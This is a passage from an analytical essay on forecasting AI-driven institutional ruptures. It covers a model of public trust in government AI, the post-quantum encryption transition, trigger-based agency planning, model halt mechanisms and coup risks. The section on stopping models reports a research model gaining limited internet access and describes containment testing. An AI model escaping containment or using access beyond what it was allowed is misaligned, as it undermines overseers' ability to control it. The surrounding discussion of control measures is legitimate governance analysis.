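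The record of human adaptation he describes is weak evidence that a given state will survive. He counts the exchange of people, crops and diseases after Columbus reached America among the shocks that states and markets absorbed. The world did absorb it, but the Aztec and Inca empires were gone within a few decades.

### A condition for the collapse of trust

Without past cases, one can try to work out from theory when a collapse would happen. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, do this for public trust in the AI systems that governments use. In their model, people's trust depends on what others think, on their own original opinion and on current controversies. If everyone is alike, the equations reduce to

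*T* next = *a* × *T* + (1 − *a*) × *T*₀ + *b* × *S*

*H* next = *γ* × *H* + *α* × *T* + *β* × *S*

*S* next = *μ* + *H* next

where *T* is trust, *T*₀ is original trust, *S* is the intensity of controversy and *H* is the memory of what went before. The number *a* measures how far people follow one another, and *b* is negative because controversy reduces trust. Memories fade more slowly when *γ* is high, and one controversy leads to more when *β* is high. The last two numbers are *α*, the effect of trust on later controversy, and *μ*, the amount of controversy that arises anyway.

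When *α* and *b* are small, trust recovers from a scandal if *γ* + *β* is below about 1. In the baseline simulation *γ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.4, so the effect of a scandal shrinks by about 10 per cent each period, and half of it is gone after seven periods. Recovery slows as the sum approaches 1, as in critical slowing down. If *β* rises above 0.5 with *γ* unchanged, the effect grows without limit.

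The condition does not depend on original trust, *T*₀, so a system's popularity does not show how close it is to collapse. Even a very bad scandal cannot make a stable system unstable without a lasting change, such as news media keeping old scandals in public view for longer. Once the condition holds, any small trigger is enough to cause a collapse.

All this depends on untested assumptions. The most doubtful is that *α* is positive, so that more trust leads to more controversy. Lai and colleagues reason that people pay more attention to a system they trust and react more strongly when it fails. But people might just as well complain more about a system they already distrust, which would make *α* negative. No one has measured *α*, and its sign can determine whether disturbances in the model shrink or grow. With *a* = 0.8, *γ* + *β* = 0.9 and *b* = −0.2, they shrink by about 13 per cent a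 period if *α* is 0.2 and grow by about 6 per cent if it is −0.2.

The model also keeps every coefficient and the pattern of who influences whom fixed, although recommendation systems change that pattern all the time. Its simulations involve five or ten imaginary people. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fitted the model to data and that it cannot predict anything until it is fitted. Fitting it would be hard. With five years of monthly surveys, the typical error in estimating a value of 0.95 is about 0.04, so an analyst could not reliably tell a stable system from a slightly unstable one.

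Even a correct model of trust in government AI would not be enough to forecast institutional rupture. In January 2021 the Dutch cabinet resigned after the tax authority, which had used an algorithm to select people for checks, falsely accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The prime minister's party came first again in the election two months later.

### The response to a trigger, and the aftermath

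The response to a trigger is easier to forecast when the responders are organisations with written procedures. A company can rehearse shutting down a model, and an agency can practise replacing a broken system. The public's response is harder to forecast. Forecasts in the 2025 survey overestimated public concern threefold, and some of those who gave the highest figures expected job losses and safety fears to cause a sudden rise. That is one small case, and opinion could still change quickly, as it did in East Germany.

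The evidence on what would follow a rupture is mostly opinion. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure* (2026) surveyed 386 experts about a time when AI plays a much larger part in daily life. Forty-five per cent thought people would be only a little resilient or not resilient at all. On whether people would be satisfied with AI systems, 33 per cent said mostly yes, 31 per cent said mostly no, and 33 per cent expected an even balance. No event could prove most of these answers wrong. Writers on AI and government also disagree about whether AI would leave the state too weak or too strong, and it is hard to begin forecasting the aftermath until that is clearer.

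The Soviet case suggests looking at who already has the means to govern, as the republics did in 1991. After an AI-driven rupture, bodies that can already raise taxes and command police would have a similar advantage over a company that can do neither.

### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Governments have spent a decade preparing for a technological rupture that nobody can date: a quantum computer able to break much of today's encryption. This encryption protects banking, government and private messages, and relies on the difficulty of mathematical problems such as factoring very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems quickly.

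The American standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers in 2016 to propose replacements for encryption methods that quantum computers could break, and published its first three standards in August 2024. The White House estimated that year that converting most federal systems by 2035 would cost about $7 billion.

A rule proposed by Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explains why officials began replacing encryption before they knew when it could be broken. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, it is already too late to protect everything, because an enemy can record messages now and read them later. With *x* = 10 and *y* = 8, an official should start at once if there is a serious chance that someone will be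 able to break the encryption within 18 years. It doesn't matter much whether the most likely date is 20 or 40 years away.

The discoveries of late 2026 tested this approach. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind the main replacements, reporting results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems, but the fourth describes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the American standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue the switch. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

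That same week American officials urged a faster switch for a different reason. *The Record* reported in December 2026 that they were reacting to unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders cannot judge how serious the discoveries are. But officials could speed up a programme already under way, because the standards existed and some organisations had adopted them. If they had started from nothing, choosing new standards alone might have taken most of a decade.

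NIST had also prepared in case its preferred replacement, lattice-based cryptography, failed. One of its first three standards, for digital signatures, does not use lattices, and in March 2025 it chose a backup encryption method based on error-correcting codes. NIST had already seen a candidate fail in 2022, when two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, another method it was considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

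Encryption is an unusually favourable case, though. Engineers can replace it system by system while the old version still works, they know what they are protecting, and hardly anyone loses power when they succeed. No government can keep a spare civil service ready, and proposing one would alarm existing civil servants.

### Plans for slow, steady and fast progress

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies make plans that would still work if AI progress slowed, continued at its present rate or sped up a great deal. This resembles robust decision-making, but uses agreed triggers instead of thousands of simulations. An agency would track what AI can do, sort its own uses of AI by risk, and decide beforehand which signs would trigger stricter controls, an independent review or a suspension. It would revise these arrangements every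 three or six months.

Xavier has not tested the framework in a real agency. As an example of how it might be used, a court that can decide 1,000 cases a month and receives 900 could agree to bring in extra staff and simpler procedures once it receives 950. How long it would then have before falling behind would depend on how fast cases were growing.

| Growth in cases | Time between 950 and 1,000 cases a month |
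|---|---|
| 0.5% a month | 10 months |
| 2% a month | 11 weeks |
| 10% a month | 16 days |

In the slow case the court can hire and train people after reaching the trigger, but in the fast case it needs them ready beforehand, or at least needs the legal authority to simplify its procedures at once. A review every three months would also be too slow in the fast case, because the court would be receiving about 1,200 cases a month by the first one.

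The number of cases is a better trigger here than an AI benchmark. METR's measure of AI software skill roughly doubled within three weeks in spring 2026, when METR tested one new model, but this alone gave courts no reason to change anything. For other dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, waiting for visible effects would be reckless, so a capability test is the only sensible trigger.

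### Stopping a model

A company that runs a dangerous model can switch it off. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

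This is a good precaution because nobody has to forecast when a model will misbehave or what it will try to do. It is also easy to test, since staff can give the order and time the result. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, so a faster switch makes almost no difference if the company takes a week to notice a problem.

A halt is also much easier before release than afterwards. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, because anyone may have a copy. If hospitals, banks and tax offices depend on a model, stopping it could cause the breakdown that the halt was meant to prevent. The encryption programme suggests that these users could reduce this risk by keeping a second system that does not rely on the same model and practising the switch to it.

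### Ruptures that such preparation would not prevent

New encryption protects a state's communications but gives no one a reason to obey the state. If officials expect machines to replace them and start looking after themselves, as Soviet officials did when Moscow weakened, secure messages will not keep them loyal. None of these measures would stop a cascade of protest against a government that people already detest, though some might delay it by helping the government watch its citizens more safely.

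Gradual disempowerment would give planners no obvious moment to act. It could happen even if each transfer of work or authority to AI passed its own risk review and no model misbehaved. An agency could set a trigger here too, such as a minimum share of decisions that a person can still overturn, but it would have to choose the figure long before anyone felt that something was wrong.

Halt mechanisms are least useful against a coup by the people who control them. A leader who has taken over the army's AI systems will not order them to stop, and could use the same mechanism to disable a rival's systems. Requiring several people from different organisations to approve any use of the mechanism would make such a coup harder, but it would also make it much harder to stop a runaway model in 35 seconds. A partial solution is to let any one of them stop a model but require all of them to agree before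 it restarts, although each could then shut down systems the whole government depends on.
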